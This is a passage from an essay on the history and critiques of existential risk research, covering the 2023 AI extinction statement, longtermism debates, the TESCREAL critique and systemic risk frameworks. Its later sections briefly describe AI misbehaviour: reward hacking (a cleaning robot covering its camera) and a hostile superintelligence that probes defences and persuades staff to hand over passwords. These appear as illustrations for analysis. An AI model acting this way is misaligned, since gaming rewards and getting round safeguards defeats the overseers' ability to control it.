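Sandberg himself, however, attributes the subject's credibility among AI practitioners to the papers that the Oxford staff published at AI conferences. In 2016, for example, Armstrong and a co-author presented one on machines that people can safely interrupt. The referees for such a paper had to judge its mathematics, and it would have made no difference to them that the author's colleagues studied pandemics.

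Krueger gives a similar account in the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*. He recalls that AI researchers dismissed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". Krueger's colleagues also dismissed Russell, who had been speaking about the danger since 2013, as someone from an older school of AI. Krueger thinks the subject gained some legitimacy in 2016 from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper, and from the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference. Even then, researchers were mostly polite and uninterested. In his view, large language models finally showed them that the problems were real.

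That makes the mid-2010s an early date for saying that the subject could stand alone. It had its own centres and donors by then, but little respect. In November 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni apologised for quoting an unnamed senior AI researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The apology appeared with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni's views by Dafoe and Russell (2016). Some technical researchers still distance themselves from the subject. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger quotes one who does "alignment" (getting AI systems to act on the right values) but "not that crazy safety stuff".

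Defenders can reasonably reply that someone had to pay Armstrong for the five years before that 2016 paper, when few computer science departments would have hired him to write it. Although Krueger emphasizes technical work, he also thinks AI researchers discussed the danger only because *Superintelligence* annoyed them into defending themselves in public. Bostrom had begun that book as a survey of existential risks, at an institute whose donor had asked for work on big questions, not on AI. This supports Sandberg's original claim about the institute, but it supports the claim about the list only if Martin or Oxford would have refused an institute for AI alone, and nobody knows whether they would have.

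The list probably helped more with governments. Sandberg names eight colleagues whom the British Parliament invited to present their work, at least two of whom specialised in biological risks. He says that COVID-19 made officials pay more attention to global risks in general, and that they already knew the institute as a useful partner. In 2021 its AI and biosecurity researchers worked together on a report about Britain's resilience to extreme risks, so an official worried about the next pandemic would also have read about AI. Rees makes a similar claim about the Cambridge centre in his preface to Beard, Rees and colleagues' *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), saying that its research has "gained traction with policymakers". Both men helped to build the institutes they describe, and most of their examples date from after AI had centres of its own.

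### One sentence in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, which Krueger had initiated. It read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In the preamble, the center explained that people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared this concern.

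More than 300 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported the news. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. Bengio's signature was a large change from ten years earlier, when he was one of Krueger's sceptical supervisors. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but no leader of Meta did. Other signatories had spent their careers on other dangers, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations.

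In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued for acting early on AI by pointing out that the public had ignored pandemics before COVID-19. He also argued that action could work, because countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

The statement left out climate change, and supporters discussed the omission in the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement on a forum for effective altruists. One reader was surprised, because they thought climate was the one major risk that the world was handling fairly well. Others thought the omission was wise. They argued that AI had more in common with pandemics and nuclear weapons, since fewer people controlled it and disaster might come suddenly. They also made a tactical argument, that many people would refuse to rank AI with climate change.

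The same readers discussed the most common objection, that AI companies wanted regulations that would burden smaller rivals. Some replied that most signatories were academics, who had nothing to gain from such regulations. Another answered that professors could also benefit, because warning about extinction might draw attention away from harms they were contributing to and could do something about.

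Price and Connelly (2023) describe a hostile response in the press. The Washington Post called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who accused people worried about AI of obsessing about one kind of catastrophe and ignoring many others. Price and Connelly reply that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example is ships' captains who failed to slow down for icebergs. This argument supports studying AI at all, and it would apply equally if nobody had put AI on a list with other risks.

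The statement is weaker evidence for the shelter argument than it seems. Hinton and Bengio would have made news with almost any warning. Two months earlier, an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, signed by more than 30,000 people, had received enormous attention without relying on comparisons with other catastrophes. The comparison may still have helped recruit signatories, but it also helped that the statement was short and did not ask anyone to stop doing anything.

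Advocates have since relied on the comparison less. The title of Krueger's (2026) essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, no longer puts AI alongside other risks. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. The article compared the danger with that of an unsafe aeroplane, drug or nuclear reactor, all of which governments already regulate.

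### What the other risks may have paid

Grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war may have made AI research more respectable and research on those other dangers less so. The clearest sign of the loss is in newspaper coverage. Newspapers made Terminator jokes about the Cambridge researchers, and Sandberg collected similar headlines about Oxford, including one about "Skynet-style AI", named after the murderous computer in the Terminator films. He says his colleagues often worried that too much press coverage would spread misunderstandings of their work.

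There is less evidence that this harmed anyone's research. The Oxford biologists spoke at a United Nations meeting on biological weapons in 2017 and published their COVID-19 study in *Science*, and their colleagues' interest in superintelligence apparently didn't hurt them. McKibben, Robock and Kane chose to associate themselves with AI in 2023, but they were already well known in their own fields. A young researcher on volcanoes or food supplies, whose only post was at an existential risk centre, had more to lose from the association. Defenders can answer that some of those posts would not have existed without the centres, and that donors worried about AI helped pay for work on disease.

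Unpublished records from 2005 to 2015 could settle much of this. The minutes of appointment panels at Oxford and Cambridge would show whether outsiders accepted posts in AI because of the wider programme. A funder's rejection of a proposal on AI alone, followed by its acceptance of one that set AI among other risks, would be strong evidence for the shelter argument. Historians could also ask AI researchers when they first took the danger seriously, and why. If the list mattered, interest should have risen earlier at universities with an existential risk centre. If technical progress mattered more, interest should have risen at about the same time everywhere, after the advances of 2012 or the arrival of large language models. To find out whether the grouping harmed research on the other risks, someone would need to read referees' reports on grant applications from the centres' volcanologists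 and biologists, and ask colleagues elsewhere whether they had ever declined to work with these scientists.

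## The case that the shared list carried its founders' values into the science

Three pairs of critics think that the founders' moral and political views shaped which dangers went on the shared list and which were considered most important, but they make different claims. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to how the field defines and ranks risks. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry object to its approach to security. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres write mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most mental tasks, and trace the ideas behind that race to eugenics.

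Several of these critics worked in the field themselves. When they wrote, Cremer was at the Oxford institute, and Kemp and Hobson were at the Cambridge centre.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) called the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and argued that it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Together, these beliefs imply that a future with vast numbers of happy posthumans would be worth far more than the present, and that people should, in at least some situations, choose whatever is best for that future.

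Cremer and Kemp find these beliefs in the definition of existential risk itself. In 2013 Bostrom tied humanity's potential to "technological maturity", the stage at which people control nature about as fully as they ever could. By that standard, never reaching that stage is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. A billion years of sustainable, equal societies without major technological progress would be in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would see the two as equally bad.

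Later definitions are less specific. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but left open what that potential is. He suggested that people first make themselves safe and then settle the question together in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that this is circular, because nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without knowing what it is. They also note that Ord's last chapter still dwells on spreading through space and on transhumanist hopes. They credit Bostrom with stating his values openly, which allows readers to reject them.

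This criticism is strong against the listed outcomes that people would survive, such as a world that stops inventing things. It is weaker against extinction, which Cremer and Kemp agree almost everyone would want to avoid. A machine that killed everyone would belong on the list under nearly any definition, so the founders' values influenced how AI ranked more than whether it was included.

### How future lives change the ranking

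Suppose one catastrophe kills 90% of the 8 billion people alive and another kills all of them. Someone who counts only those deaths compares 7.2 billion with 8 billion and concludes that extinction is about 11% worse.

A longtermist also counts the people who would never be born. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a revised version of their paper, cites a low estimate of 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future people if humanity stays on Earth. If the survivors of the smaller catastrophe rebuild, and their descendants eventually become just as numerous, extinction would mean the loss of over a million times as many lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison famous in 1984. He thought the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%.

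The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects the premise about unborn people. Cremer and Kemp report that she thinks extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it prevents births. On a view like hers, the two catastrophes are close to equally bad. Extinction kills 800 million more people, but in the smaller catastrophe those people survive to grieve in a ruined world. Someone else might think that humanity's existence matters in itself, and so consider extinction much worse without counting future lives.

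The choice matters most when the smaller catastrophe is also the likelier one. The expected loss from each is:

chance of the catastrophe × (people killed + chance that humanity never recovers × future lives)

The ranking can change if, for example, the smaller catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening this century and extinction has a 0.1% chance. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

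| Lives that count | Expected loss: 90% die | Expected loss: everyone dies | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 720 million | 8 million | The smaller catastrophe, by 90 times |
| Future people too, if survivors have a 0.1% chance of never recovering | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | Extinction, by 10 times |
| Future people too, if survivors have a 5% chance of never recovering | 50 trillion | 10 trillion | The smaller catastrophe, by 5 times |

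Counting future lives can reverse the ranking of the two risks, but a judgement about whether survivors would recover can change it back. With these probabilities, the risks are about equal when the survivors have a 1% chance of never recovering. Replacing 10¹⁶ with Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁴ would give the same result, because it multiplies both losses by the same factor.

Nobody knows how likely recovery would be. Cremer and Kemp say that whether a single global catastrophe could permanently change humanity's course is one of the great unanswered questions of history. They conclude that the field cannot draw a sharp line between existential risks and lesser ones. They think researchers who try will favour dangers for which they can tell a complete story ending in everyone's death. A field that searches for one hazard that kills everyone, they write, "will end up writing science fiction".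 Such stories are easier to tell about AI than about climate change, because scientists have measured climate change for decades but have no data on machines that do not exist.

### Whether worry about AI depends on these values

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan argues that people can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or longtermism. Most of those who worry about it expect advanced AI within decades and think disaster is reasonably likely, not a one-in-a-billion chance. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive means 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people.

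Brennan also points out that most of the people whom climate change will harm have not been born yet, so refusing to count future people weakens the case for climate policy too. Ord put the chance that climate change causes extinction at about one in a thousand. Brennan suggests that a consistent longtermist who believed that figure should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Brennan thinks longtermists and their critics really disagree about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

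That is true if the danger from AI is large and near. If its probability is more like 0.1%, philosophy matters a great deal, as the table shows. The argument therefore depends on the probability, and Cremer and Kemp doubt the estimates. Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years partly because of a survey of machine learning researchers, which Cremer and Kemp consider poor evidence for that purpose. The 2023 statement on extinction has since shown that many leading AI researchers take the danger seriously, including some who became concerned long after the field's founders did. That makes it harder to attribute AI's place on the list to the founders' ethics alone, though the statement gave no probability.

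Cremer and Kemp also think the founders' values affected the advice they gave. Ord recommended research on safe AGI rather than a delay, as did a 2021 report for British policymakers. Cremer and Kemp think this advice rests on an assumption that technology will arrive whatever people decide. As a counterexample, they cite weather modification, which the American military used to try to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. A 1976 treaty banned such uses, and further research seems to have dwindled.

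Events have since weakened this part of the argument. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development, and Yudkowsky has argued for an indefinite one. Both belong to the circle where Cremer and Kemp expected resistance to stopping technology.

### A small and similar group

Cremer and Kemp also claim that the people who hold these views are few and unlike the rest of humanity. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may still be correct, but they object to relying on one such view when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

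Cremer and Kemp think reputation and money keep the approach in place. By May 2021, other authors had cited Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 a total of 1,046 times, and a 2018 paper with an alternative framework only 24 times. Bostrom's papers had been out for longer, but even per year they had nearly five times as many citations. Some citations of Bostrom will have come from critics. The main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Cremer and Kemp's tally of grants shows how much the field owes to a few very rich donors.

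Other writers describe the same circle. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces effective altruism to Peter Singer's utilitarianism, Bostrom's work on threats to humanity, early AI research and newly rich donors from Silicon Valley. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) notes that many of the effective altruists who championed longtermism were affiliated with Bostrom's institute.

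But many researchers do not fit the description. Rees was never a transhumanist and gave far more space to climate change than to superintelligence. His colleagues at Cambridge studied volcanoes and wildlife. Brennan says it is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about AI and reject transhumanism. It is unclear how much these points weaken the case, since Beard and Torres judged in 2020 that perhaps a large majority of the field's scholars were longtermist effective altruists.

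Cremer and Kemp allow for exceptions by calling the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model like "capitalism" that no real case matches exactly. This is fair, but it makes their claim hard to test. If a researcher can reject two of the three beliefs and still count as working within the approach, almost nobody in the field could be a counterexample.

### What happened when the paper circulated

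If a small group of scholars and donors protects the approach, its critics should meet resistance. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on an effective altruism forum, Cremer (2021) reported that she and Kemp met resistance to their paper. The published paper was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. She wrote that they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in arguments over whether to publish. Some reviewers told them that the techno-utopian approach did not exist and that the community welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared offending funders.

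Cremer named none of these people and wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified. The funders who replied said the fears were not justified. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, apologised for what Cremer and Kemp had gone through and offered to help find money for similar critiques. A grantmaker named Nick wrote that the paper would not count against them or their institutions in his decisions. Another commenter agreed and added that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which also makes grants, said it was interested in funding critiques.

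Colleagues were more divided about the paper itself. The most detailed critic, who signed as Rubi, called it poorly argued and too broad. Rubi complained that Cremer and Kemp ignored the case for Bostrom's differential technological development. They also recommended democratic control of the field's decisions without saying how future generations would vote. Another commenter objected to their suggestion that people who value freedom or equality might find a future without industry acceptable, because almost half of all children might die in such a future.

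Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant to list open questions, not settle them. They also said that Rubi's call for a narrower paper resembled a criticism from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had asked them to concentrate on one section and also to compare the approach with every alternative.

The discussion then turned to whether funders should limit the spread of ideas they consider harmful. Rubi thought they had a responsibility to do so, though not by cutting off Cremer and Kemp. Others found this alarming, and one wrote that if many people in the community held a strong form of this view, it would support Cremer's complaint.

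The funders' public assurances were probably sincere, but they could not show how grantmakers would judge a critic's next application. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, published under a pseudonym, questions the assurances, arguing that grantmakers have similar backgrounds and that few deep critiques win money. But it gives no count of rejected applications, and Cremer did not report losing a grant. Her account is better evidence that researchers feared retaliation than that funders retaliated. Fear alone can still keep researchers from publishing criticism, and there would be no record of the papers they dropped.

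Cremer, writing on the forum as CarlaZoeC, later said that effective altruists had "so far been kind" to her since publication. But she had also sent MacAskill proposals for reform, and she never heard back after he said he would forward them to his team. One of her ideas, that the movement should make its funding decisions collectively within five years, drew a blunt reply titled *The EA community does not own its donors' money*.

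### Security as a neutral good

Cremer and Kemp also warn that attempts to prevent a catastrophe can cause one. Their main example is Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis". He imagined an invention that would let almost anyone destroy a city, and argued that civilisation might then survive only with worldwide surveillance. People might have to wear "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, and officials could send police or drones when they saw something suspicious. The technology was hypothetical, but Bostrom also addressed policymakers and suggested that the surveillance system might have to exist before the invention did.

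Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, think such proposals come from a wider failure to examine the idea of security. In their view, researchers have treated security as plainly good and achievable once people know the facts. They attribute this to the field's rationalist roots and its limited contact with sociology and social theory. Sociologists and scholars of international relations have long asked who benefits when leaders invoke security.

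Hobson and Corry draw on the theory of securitisation, which describes how a leader presents something as a threat to survival and so wins acceptance for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, proposed in 2020 to apply this logic to humanity as a whole. Hobson and Corry praise him for addressing the subject openly but see two dangers in the idea.

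One argument concerns the word "humanity". Colonisers once used the idea of humanity to exclude people they called savages. Even a definition that includes everybody may hide that some people create the risks while others are more exposed to them. The shared list depends on this word because an asteroid and an AI system have little in common except that both could kill everyone.

The other danger is that governments will treat risks as threats. A missile in flight is a threat, and emergency measures against it can end once it has hit or missed. A risk, such as the spread of knowledge about viruses, is only a condition that might one day lead to harm. Emergency measures against risks might therefore never end, and the states or experts who defined the danger would keep their powers.

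Hobson and Corry describe what could happen, but they do not document a case in which existential risk research led to such measures. Cremer and Kemp give historical examples from other fields. They note that the United States took only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to adopt the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the government's powers. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where leaders had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. These examples show that fear can expand state power, but a politician who cites extinction doesn't have to ask for emergency powers. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, for example, would need a vote in Congress like any other law.

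### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

Torres worked briefly on what became Cremer and Kemp's paper. In late 2020, Kemp and Torres invited Cremer to work with them on an early draft. According to Cremer, she and Kemp parted from Torres because the two of them wanted a different tone and content, and because Torres had already published much of the draft as a short book. Cremer wanted to start a debate within effective altruism, while Torres wanted to warn people against the movement. She thought many of Torres's arguments lacked rigour but often contained a point worth developing.

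Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later made a more sweeping argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in 2024. Their acronym stands for seven overlapping movements:

- **Transhumanism**, as defined earlier.
- **Extropianism**, the movement Bostrom and Sandberg belonged to in the 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
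- **Cosmism**, which Brennan considers almost the same as Extropianism.
- **Rationalism**, the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism**.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises the argument. Gebru and Torres say that much of the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They claim that eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for harmful systems. They apply this criticism both to people who promote AGI and to people who fear it. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces AI's boosters and its "doomers" to common origins.

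The historical evidence is partly sound. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper (Jaiswal, 2025), distinguishes a first wave of eugenics, in which eugenicists tried to control who had children, from a second, in which enthusiasts looked to genetic engineering and similar technologies. Julian Huxley, whom Gebru and Torres use to link eugenics with transhumanism, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Bell and Taillandier's independent history also found eugenicists among the founders of modern transhumanism. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a genetic decline in intelligence, though he expected other developments to make it irrelevant.

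An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were committed eugenicists who developed much of modern statistics, and scientists still use their methods because they work. Likewise, Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether a machine with badly chosen goals could kill everyone. Gebru and Torres's claim that old prejudices have survived is about the present, so researchers can check it against what people in these movements do now.

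Brennan also disputes the grouping, because Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. They share assumptions, such as that AI will transform the future, but Republicans and Democrats also share a belief in elections. Brennan thinks the label can help outsiders notice these assumptions, but that Torres too often treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. The organisation Globaia, in its guide to the paper, similarly cautions that not everyone associated with these movements accepts all of their views, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to the movements.

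### A test from 2026

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro build on Gebru and Torres by adding measurements. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and stated in advance which results would count against their argument. AI safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook AI ethics. 78% of the ethics papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 11% of the safety papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities.

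Some of this gap comes from the method. Silva and Oduro put each paper in a single category and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper about racism was unlikely to count as safety. Their search for papers about race across all categories is a better test. They found 254, of which only 3 described racial harm in safety terms. This shows a real division between the two subjects, but not that eugenics caused it. Papers on aviation safety may mention race just as rarely, and comparing them with AI safety papers would help show whether the history of transhumanism contributed to the division.

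Silva and Oduro also quote Max Tegmark's reply to a 2023 question about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro take this as a sign of whose suffering AI safety leaves out. But the remark doesn't depend on longtermism, because extinction would also kill everyone who now suffers from surveillance or racism. It leaves open how likely extinction is, and how much present harm people should accept to make it less likely.

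## Two opposite cases against a common list

Two other groups of researchers object to the list, more for its structure than for its founders' values. Those who take the systemic approach say it separates dangers that people should study together. Many people in AI safety have worked as if AI did not belong on the list, because they think a machine pursuing a goal is a different kind of problem from a volcano or a virus.

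### What a list of hazards leaves out

In disaster research, a hazard such as an earthquake is only one part of a risk. The harm also depends on whether people live near the fault (exposure), how easily their buildings collapse (vulnerability), and how quickly rescuers arrive (response). Early existential risk researchers mostly studied hazards rather than exposure, vulnerability or response.

Baum and the Japanese environmental researcher Itsuki Handoh made an early attempt to widen the subject. *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (Baum and Handoh, 2014) combined existential risk research with Earth scientists' work on "planetary boundaries", which are limits on how much people should alter the environment. One of these limits is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, meant to keep the climate away from thresholds such as the collapse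 of ice sheets. Nobody knows exactly where those thresholds lie, so staying within the limit makes safety likely but not certain. Baum and Handoh proposed that society choose an acceptable probability of crossing a threshold and then calculate the limit from it. They also wanted to find thresholds in human systems, since societies can collapse too.

Baum (2014), in *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, used the example of phosphorus. Phosphorus from fertiliser washes into rivers and seas and lowers the oxygen in the water, and in the worst case most ocean life would die. Baum thought this probably could not happen for thousands of years, and that civilisation might manage without seafood. Joining the two kinds of research can therefore lower a danger's rank as well as raise it.

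Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, put the wider view into a formula:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

"Governing Boring Apocalypses", a paper that approached the subject from law and policy, described the hazard as "what kills us", the vulnerability as "how we die", and exposure as the contact between the two. Risk is the product of all three, so a modest hazard can create a large risk in a fragile world. The paper used "boring apocalypses" to mean slow and tangled routes to disaster. For example, a civilisation might spend decades exhausting its soil and weakening its institutions until an ordinary drought destroyed it.

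They sorted vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come from being human, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody acted, such as the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes. People create others by accident, for instance when farmers everywhere grow the same few crops. A few are deliberate. The United States, for example, keeps missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false, to deter attack. The list also includes "Terminator headlines", because a public that laughs at a danger will not prepare for it.

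Liu and colleagues thought that research on AI had concentrated too much on a superintelligence with the wrong values. They agreed that such a machine would be enough to cause an existential disaster, but argued that one could happen without it. AI surveillance, for example, might stop someone from engineering a plague, but it might also help a dictatorship find its opponents or reveal the hidden weapons on which nuclear deterrence depends. That last danger is hard to place on a list with separate entries for AI and nuclear war. Liu and colleagues also worried that governments might fund technical AI safety research and then think they had done enough.

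Their evidence for boring apocalypses is weaker than their criticism of the list. It comes largely from the collapse of past civilisations, and none of those collapses threatened people on other continents. Their scheme is also hard to apply to AI, which it classes as a hazard, a deliberate vulnerability and a form of exposure. AI may well be all three, but the scheme does little to help decide which matters most.

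*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and their Cambridge colleagues, took a more practical approach. It defined a critical system as one whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. It then recorded which systems each of eight scenarios, including an attack with weaponised AI, would damage and how the damage would spread. A cyberattack, for instance, could move through digital networks and shut down power plants, mines and hospitals, and a self-copying program would make it faster.

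Avin and colleagues found failures of prevention harder to put in a table. A pandemic that begins because nobody was monitoring farm animals spreads the same way as one that escapes from a laboratory, but preventing them takes different policies. They also cited the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. They cautioned that a measure useful against several hazards is not automatically the best one, since its cost and the probability of each hazard matter too.

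Beard, Holt and colleagues later applied these tools to climate change, because they thought nobody had a way to verify claims that it threatens humanity's survival. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that people should speak of global catastrophic risk in the singular, since the dangers all contribute to one overall risk. Its twelve authors include Kemp, Hobson, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg, so the idea has support from critics of the field's founders and from one of Bostrom's closest colleagues.

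They add two terms to the older vocabulary. Amplification occurs when a small event causes much greater damage. In 2021, for example, a ship stuck in the Suez Canal cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk is danger that stays dormant until something else happens. After a collapse, for example, survivors might be unable to rebuild industry because earlier generations had burned the fossil fuels that were easiest to reach.

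Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable as it has become more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. They borrow the image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do.

### A faulty program and a fragile food supply

An invented case, built from weaknesses these researchers describe, shows how the two ways of working differ. Suppose electricity companies in many countries use the same AI program to balance supply and demand. During a severe heatwave, the program meets conditions its training did not cover and shuts down several national grids. Engineers disconnect it within a day, but the shutdown has damaged equipment that takes months to replace. Irrigation pumps and fertiliser factories stop, and harvests fail in two of the few countries that export most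 of the world's grain. Their governments ban exports to protect their own citizens, prices rise further, and people in poor importing countries starve.

| Question | Hazard-by-hazard account | Systemic account |
|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | A program that makes a serious mistake | A mistake that reaches many grids at once, and a food supply that depends on them |
| Does it belong in the field? | Hardly, because the program has no harmful goal and people can switch it off | Yes, and a solar storm or a cyberattack could start the same chain |
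| What would help? | Better testing of the program | Also manual controls, spare equipment, grain stores and an agreement not to ban exports |
| What might researchers miss? | The export bans, which cause much of the harm | Why the program failed, and whether the next one will fail in a worse way |

To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance over ten years that the program fails everywhere at once, 40% of the world's grain depends on the affected grids, and farmers would lose half of that grain. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2% of one year's harvest. Halving any of the three numbers halves the loss, so backup pumps could do as much good as a better program. Unlike the better program, the pumps would also help after a solar storm.

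This is a strong argument for the systemic approach to global catastrophic risk but a weaker one for existential risk, because a famine of this kind could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that human extinction "remains a high bar". They suggest latent risk could lead to extinction, because small and scattered groups of survivors might be unable to cooperate well enough to keep going after a global collapse.

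### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

Liu and colleagues allow for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. Their main examples are a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable and the shutdown of a simulation that people unknowingly live in. A hostile superintelligence could be another exception, because it would react to people's defences.

The formula works best when the hazard is independent of the vulnerability. For example, a grid's weakness doesn't make a solar storm more likely to hit it. If a grid has ten weak points and an accident is equally likely to strike any of them, repairing nine cuts the risk from accidents by 90%. But an attacker who can find the tenth will still succeed, and a very capable attacker might even create an eleventh, perhaps by persuading an employee to hand over a password. Removing known vulnerabilities could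 therefore greatly reduce the risk from accidents while offering very little protection against a superintelligence.

Supporters of the systemic approach can answer that no machine starts out all-powerful. Liu and colleagues suggest that a system with human-level ability might do enormous harm in a fragile world. If the world were sturdier, the system would need to be more capable to do the same harm, which might give people time to notice and stop it.

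*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, takes a middle position. It divides the path to extinction into three stages, in which a danger starts causing damage, grows into a global catastrophe, and reaches everyone. People can prevent the first, respond in time to stop the second, and be resilient enough to survive the third. If each defence fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail one time in a thousand.

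The reasoning is sound for volcanoes and most diseases, but it assumes that the three defences fail independently, and with superintelligence they might not. A machine clever enough to defeat the first defence might defeat the other two for the same reason. The chance of losing everything would then stay near one in ten, and prevention would deserve most of the effort.

### How AI safety built its own agenda

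The idea that machines are dangerous because of what they try to do is much older than the shared list. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared that increasingly capable machines might dominate people. If Wiener was right, the danger comes from how machines are designed, and their designers are best placed to deal with it. This is the basic case for treating AI separately, and researchers have mostly made it through what they chose to work on.

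They needed a research programme that engineers would recognise, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave them one in 2016. Its six authors, who included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, described five problems, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate them:

- **Negative side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking:** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
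- **Scalable oversight:** People can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback what it may throw away.
- **Safe exploration:** While trying out new ways to clean, it must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** It learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

An engineer can work on all five problems without holding any view about extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, nevertheless see the paper that lists them as a technical version of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns. They connect side effects with Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and scalable oversight with the problem of supervising a superintelligence.

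The five problems also show that the argument for separating AI from other risks covers only part of the subject. It fits reward hacking, in which a machine finds a way around its designers' intentions. But distributional shift is an ordinary engineering fault, and it brought down the grids in the invented case above. AI safety researchers and systemic risk researchers would both study that failure, the former starting with the AI system and the latter with the grids.

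AI safety's institutions developed more slowly than its research agenda. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still described AI safety as a nascent community with no conference of its own, although it had regular workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the largest AI conferences. By then Cambridge had a centre devoted to AI, and Oxford's governance team was becoming independent. Researchers used LessWrong and a more selective site, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member of the forum, and that people must first earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

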